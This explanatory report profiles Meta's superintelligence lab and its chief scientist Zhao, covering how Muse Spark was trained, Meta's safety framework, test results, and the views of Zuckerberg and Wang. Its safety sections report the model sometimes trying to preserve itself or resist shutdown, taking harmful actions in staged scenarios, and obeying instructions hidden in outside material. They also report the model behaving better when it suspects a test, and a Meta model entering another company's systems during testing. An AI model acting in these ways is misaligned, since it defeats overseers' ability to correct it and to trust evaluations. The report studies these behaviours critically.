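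Zuckerberg's wording supports this. In the June memo, "a new lab" meant the group that would develop the next models, which is TBD Lab's job. If "our new lab" meant the same in July, Zhao's main responsibility is the research behind Meta's largest models, inside a group that Wang manages. SuanNi's *Alexandr Wang on Meta* also lists setting the scientific agenda as Zhao's task, separately from TBD Lab, Friedman's products and Daniel Gross's computing infrastructure. But this is a second-hand summary of Wang's views and weak evidence on its own.

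In such a lab, setting the agenda usually means choosing which ideas to test on small models and which of those merit an expensive large training run. This is separate from hiring staff or deciding when to release a product. The Decoder reported in *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* that FAIR was to supply ideas Meta could later use in larger models. Some of FAIR's work would therefore reach the people Zhao directs.

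Meta later appointed two senior researchers whose work is close to Zhao's. Dawn Song became vice president of AI research in June 2026. Zhao's X profile still described him as MSL's chief scientist in July, although the headline of Hale (2026), *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, could suggest that Song had replaced him. Luke Metz joined MSL in August, as a source confirmed to Fried (2026) in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Metz had worked with Zhao on ChatGPT, and both are among the first twelve names in its acknowledgments. He had since moved to the startup Thinking Machines Lab and then back to OpenAI.

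### How Meta built Muse Spark

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. It is a reasoning model that works with images as well as text, uses outside tools and can coordinate several copies of itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes nine months of rebuilding, so the work began around the time of Zhao's appointment. In that period the lab changed the model's architecture, the optimization method and how it selected pre-training data.

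To measure the improvement, Meta trained a series of small models and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the computation spent on training it. A common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

where *C* is the amount of computation, *L* is the model's prediction error, and the other three numbers come from fitting the curve to the small models. *L*∞ is the error that would remain however much computation one added. The curve makes it possible to estimate how much computation a new method needs to match an older model. Suppose the older model needed 100 units and the new curve reaches the same error at 8. The new method is then 12.5 times as efficient.

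Meta reported that it could match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computation. This is a large gain for nine months, but the baseline is a model that had disappointed Meta. The company added that Muse Spark was much more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, which presumably leaves out rivals that keep their training figures secret. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's size, architecture or training data either. Meta had let others download its Llama models, but it moved away from that practice with Muse Spark.

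Meta called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder". Each generation tests the methods before the company commits to a bigger model, according to Fortune (2026). Finding out that a method doesn't work takes less compute on a small model. The plan depends on the gains continuing at larger sizes, which results from small models can suggest but not guarantee.

### Reinforcement learning and shorter reasoning

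After pre-training Muse Spark, Meta trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, the method behind o1. Such training is often unstable, but Meta reported smooth and predictable gains in both pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt, and pass@16, the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts.

If a model solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent. But if it always takes the same approach, it either succeeds every time or fails every time, and extra attempts don't help. Reinforcement learning can make a model's attempts more alike, so that pass@1 rises but pass@16 doesn't.

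In Meta's training, both scores kept rising, each gaining a roughly constant amount every time the number of training steps doubled. Meta concluded that the model had become more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. These scores came from the training problems, but accuracy also rose steadily on tasks the model had not seen.

Long chains of reasoning are expensive for a company that wants to serve billions of users. Meta therefore rewarded correct answers and penalized thinking time. In simplified form, the training maximized

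$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[T(y)]$$

where *R* is again the reward for a correct answer, *T* is the length of the reasoning, and λ sets the price of length. Suppose the price is 0.01 per thousand tokens. An approach that uses 20,000 tokens and is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. One that uses 5,000 tokens and is right 75 percent of the time scores 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, so training favors the shorter approach even though it is slightly less accurate.

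On some tests, including the mathematics exam AIME, Muse Spark at first improved by thinking longer. Then the penalty on length took effect and the model solved problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta called "thought compression". Later its solutions grew longer again and its results improved further. A plausible explanation is that longer thinking at first corrected enough wrong answers to outweigh the penalty, and did so again once the model had learned to waste fewer tokens.

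Meta also ran several agents in parallel. A single agent that thinks four times as long keeps the user waiting about four times as long, whereas four parallel agents take little more time than one, though they still use four times the computation. Meta found that several agents gave better results than a single agent for a similar waiting time.

### Results and later models

In its parallel "Contemplating" mode, Muse Spark scored 58 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests reasoning across many disciplines, and 38 percent on FrontierScience Research, which tests scientific research tasks. Meta described the model as competitive in reasoning, health and image understanding, and said over 1,000 physicians had selected health-related training data. It acknowledged gaps in coding and long autonomous tasks, and said it was already developing larger models.

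Meta's announcement names none of the researchers who built Muse Spark. OpenAI's credits were vague, but they listed Zhao under particular headings such as the reward model. The only indication of his role in Muse Spark is that he was responsible for the lab's scientific direction while it developed the model. The emphasis on reinforcement learning and reasoning matches his experience at OpenAI, but many of his colleagues came from the same teams, and every leading lab was working on these methods by then.

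Meta released an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, in July 2026. Zuckerberg said the aim was strong models for agents, images and text "at very low cost". Meta did not compare Muse Spark 1.1 with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune reported that it ranked behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one coding leaderboard, so the weakness in coding that Meta had acknowledged in April remained.

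Meta launched a personal agent, also called Muse, in the United States on September 8. People downloaded the app more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, and it became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. The figures are evidence of demand for the product, helped by Meta's reach, but they are weak evidence of the quality of the research.

Muse Wonder, released on October 12, 2026, is the lab's first model that Meta calls frontier-class, meaning comparable to the best in the world. VentureBeat agreed that it had reached frontier performance. It reported that the model has two versions, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and that outside developers can use only the weaker one through Meta's API.

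By then the effort cost far more than hiring researchers. Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025, though the total covers more than the Muse models. Wang recalled that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, took him aside several times at a meeting in late 2025, months before Muse Spark came out. She told him that the model had to work and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", Witman reported.

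## What Zhao and his lab have said about superintelligence and safety

Zhao has said very little in public about superintelligence. His best-known statement is a Threads post from July 2025, when he became chief scientist. He wrote that he was looking forward to "building asi" (artificial superintelligence) and "aligning it to empower people", as VentureBeat reported.

In the post, Zhao commits to building superintelligence and to treating alignment as part of that job. He doesn't say how he would align such a system, how dangerous he thinks it is, when he expects it, or who should decide whether it is safe to release. "Empower people" is also incomplete as a goal. A system that gives every user more power also gives more to a user who wants to make a nerve agent, so someone has to set limits. But it would be unfair to expect a theory of alignment from a short, cheerful post about a new job.

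Since then Zhao has made no widely reported statement on alignment methods, testing, the open release of models, regulation or a pause. Neither his silence nor his work on GPT-4's reward model shows what his position is. Training with a reward model relies largely on people recognizing the better of two answers, and it is an open question how well it would work on a system whose answers people can't judge. Zhao hasn't published a view on that question.

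### Meta's safety framework

Meta has published much more about the models its lab built while Zhao was chief scientist. On April 8, 2026, the day it released Muse Spark, Meta issued the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a new version of its rules for dangerous capabilities. The rules cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down a powerful AI system, and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

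For each area Meta describes catastrophic outcomes and "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. In one scenario, a small group with little training learns enough from a model to carry out complex biological work. Meta then tests how far a model would help, before adding any safeguards, and gives it one of three ratings:

| Rating | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Meta may release it |
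| High | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario | Meta may release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Further development alone could substantially contribute, or release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Meta may continue development only if it brings the risk within acceptable levels |

Much depends on what "substantially" means, but Meta gives numbers for some tests. On BioTIER, a set of requests related to biological weapons, a model rated high must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time. When the tester disguises the requests with typical tricks, the minimum falls to 40 percent, so a model could pass while answering six in ten of them unsafely. Meta offers these figures as examples and may raise them for more capable models.

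Meta first tests a model's cybersecurity skills with simple hacking puzzles, allowing ten attempts at each. A model that scores below 75 percent in every category counts as moderate. This threshold is cautious, since a model that solves a puzzle in only 13 percent of its attempts has a 75 percent chance (1 − 0.87¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten. A model above the threshold must take harder tests, such as breaking into a whole corporate network without setting off an alarm.

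Wang, as chief AI officer, and a Director of Alignment and Risk who works under him are responsible for the ratings. Zhao's position gives him no formal role in them. Wang also runs TBD Lab, which builds the models, so the executive with the most to gain from a release also approves it. Meta's board and an internal compliance team provide some oversight, and employees can report violations anonymously.

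### The tests of Muse Spark

Meta summarized its results on launch day and gave the details in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026. Before safeguards, Muse Spark rated high for chemical and biological risk. It did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta could not rule out that it would help someone make a weapon.

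Meta responded by filtering the pre-training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and adding guardrails and monitoring to the product. Earlier models had learned how to handle one type of situation at a time. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company also taught Muse Spark the reasons behind its rules, so that the model could apply them to cases nobody had foreseen.

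The table compares Muse Spark with leading rivals of the time, using Meta's own measurements. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing biological-weapons requests (higher is better) | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| Giving in to persistent attempts to break its rules (lower is better) | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
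| Carrying out harmful multi-step tasks (lower is better) | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in outside material (lower is better) | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Harmful actions when its goals or survival are at stake (lower is better) | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

The refusal score is well above the 80 percent minimum. The lead over the rivals is less certain, because Meta tested Muse Spark with its product's guardrails in place but tested the other models through interfaces that may lack their products' guardrails. The guardrails also led the Meta AI assistant, in its faster mode, to refuse 30.3 percent of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 11.0 percent for the model alone.

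Meta rated the cyber risk moderate, mainly because Muse Spark was weaker at hacking than its rivals. It solved 65.4 percent of the CyBench puzzles on a single attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0 percent. With ten attempts, Muse Spark would probably have crossed the 75 percent threshold in at least one category, so the harder tests mattered more. It scored zero on one of these, a test of ten attack scenarios. These results are good evidence about Muse Spark, but its weakness gives no lasting protection because the lab aims to build more capable models. In August 2026, CNN reported that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

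Muse Spark did worst in tests where it acted on its own. In staged situations it took harmful actions nearly half the time, and sometimes tried to preserve itself or resist being shut down. Meta still rated the risk of loss of control moderate, mainly because it judged that the model lacked the skills to do serious damage. The model struggled to pursue a hidden aim alongside its assigned task, and could not do the long, creative research that might speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to test it.

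Meta also pointed out that attackers could not yet use its assistant to exploit tools the user had connected. That was a fair reason not to block the release in April, but the Muse agent launched in September acts on its users' behalf, so the same faults would do more harm there unless they have been fixed in newer models. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers the model updated in July, again rated the risk moderate or lower in every area with safeguards in place.

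Calibration, the subject of Zhao's doctoral research, was one of Muse Spark's weaker results. On Humanity's Last Exam, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points, on a measure that gives extra weight to large errors. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better, at about 45 points, but Meta called all the models poorly calibrated.

### A model that knows it is being tested

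Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI systems for deception, examined a near-final version of Muse Spark. Meta reported that Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated. This makes the tests less reliable, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will look safer than it is.

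How much safer depends on how often it suspects a test and how much its behavior then changes. Let *s* be the share of tests the model recognizes, *g*₁ its rate of good behavior in those, and *g*₀ its rate in the others. If it treats ordinary users as it treats the tests it doesn't recognize, the results overstate its good behavior by

$$s\,(g_1-g_0)$$

If a model recognizes 20 percent of tests and behaves well in 95 percent of those, but in only 80 percent of the others, it will score 83 percent overall. That is 3 points higher than the 80 percent its users will experience.

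Meta found suspicions of being tested in 19.8 percent of Muse Spark's samples from public tests but in only 2.0 percent of those from Meta's internal tests. Public material may have made the public tests easier to recognize. Meta followed up on 20 evaluations and found signs in three that this awareness had affected the model's behavior. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release the model. Meta concluded that the problem needed more research but should not delay the launch.

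That was a defensible decision for a model with limited abilities. However, the figures cover only the suspicions Muse Spark expressed, and it may have had others. Meta also acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behavior alone could not rule this out. Meta was less cautious in its launch-day safety post, where it wrote that its evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacks the autonomy needed to pose such risks.

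### Mark Zuckerberg's position

In *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, Zuckerberg called balance of power "the foundation of safety". He fears that a few institutions will control superintelligence, and argued that trusting an absolute power to look after humanity has historically not ended well. People also disagree about what makes a good life, so he would give everyone a capable personal agent, with free versions for billions of people, and let them decide how to use it.

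Zuckerberg was also surprised that so many AI developers talk of doom. He could not understand why anyone who expected AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it. This is a reasonable challenge to his competitors' motives, but it doesn't affect whether they are right about the danger.

His argument is strongest against tyranny, because it is harder for one company or government to dominate the rest if many people have strong AI. The argument is much weaker against loss of control, because spreading a system widely does not help if nobody can control it. Biological weapons are also a problem for the argument, since one attacker can kill many people before anyone else's agent can respond. Meta accepts this in its own framework, under which it withholds help with such weapons from everyone. Wide access would also leave Meta in control, since it would still train the agents,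 run the computers and set the rules.

Sunil (2026) reported in *'Superintelligence is arriving'* that Zuckerberg has rejected a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a global slowdown. In September 2026, Zuckerberg argued that labs have their own incentives to align their models. They do have an incentive, since few people want an assistant that disobeys them, but it is weaker when a fault is rare, hurts someone other than the customer, or disappears whenever the model detects what looks like a test.

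### Alexandr Wang's position

Wang posted a much darker assessment on X on November 22, 2026, two days after an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Wang thought the proof showed that new models would soon be "clearly superhuman" at improving themselves and would greatly speed up research in fields such as biology and weapons. Sunil reported that Wang thought the scientific and technical obstacles to more capable AI had probably been overcome, which made safety, alignment and security extremely urgent.

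Wang's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. He found it hard to imagine that people could keep control if this process were "fully unconstrained", or if they faced a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than themselves in every field. He also criticized treating superintelligence as inevitable as "lazy thinking", and said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

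A skeptic could reply that success at mathematical proofs need not carry over to building better AI systems, which, unlike proofs, are hard to check. Wang also did not say what the industry should do instead, beyond taking "meaningfully different actions". A gradual handover would be hard to address under Meta's own framework, which covers only immediate or irreversible catastrophes and leaves slower harms to the company's other processes.

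The evidence does not support the claim in some accounts that Meta backed an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement. The headline of Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026) attributed the warning to the company, but Wang had posted it on his own account. His essay did not call for a halt, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*. Members of Congress who quoted him, including Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, called for the ban.

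In a follow-up post, Wang said that Zuckerberg had asked all labs, including Meta's, to devote "the vast majority of compute" to serving people instead of to recursive self-improvement. This is a loose limit on the share of compute used for self-improvement. Meta expects its 2026 capital spending to be well over $100 billion, so if computing power followed spending, even a tenth of that computing power would be worth more than $10 billion. Faisal reported that Wang also said Meta had delayed its Muse models by months over safety concerns.

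### Where Zuckerberg and Wang differ

Zuckerberg and Wang agree that superintelligence should give people more power over their own lives, and both want most computing power to go to users. They disagree about the main danger. Zuckerberg worries most about who will control superintelligence, while Wang doubts that anyone could control it if it improved itself without limits. Wang also wants the whole industry to change course, which is hard without some of the coordination Zuckerberg has resisted.

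Zhao works with both Zuckerberg and Wang and has not publicly endorsed either man's position. His phrase about aligning superintelligence "to empower people" is consistent with either, and he wrote it more than a year before Zuckerberg's essay and Wang's warning.
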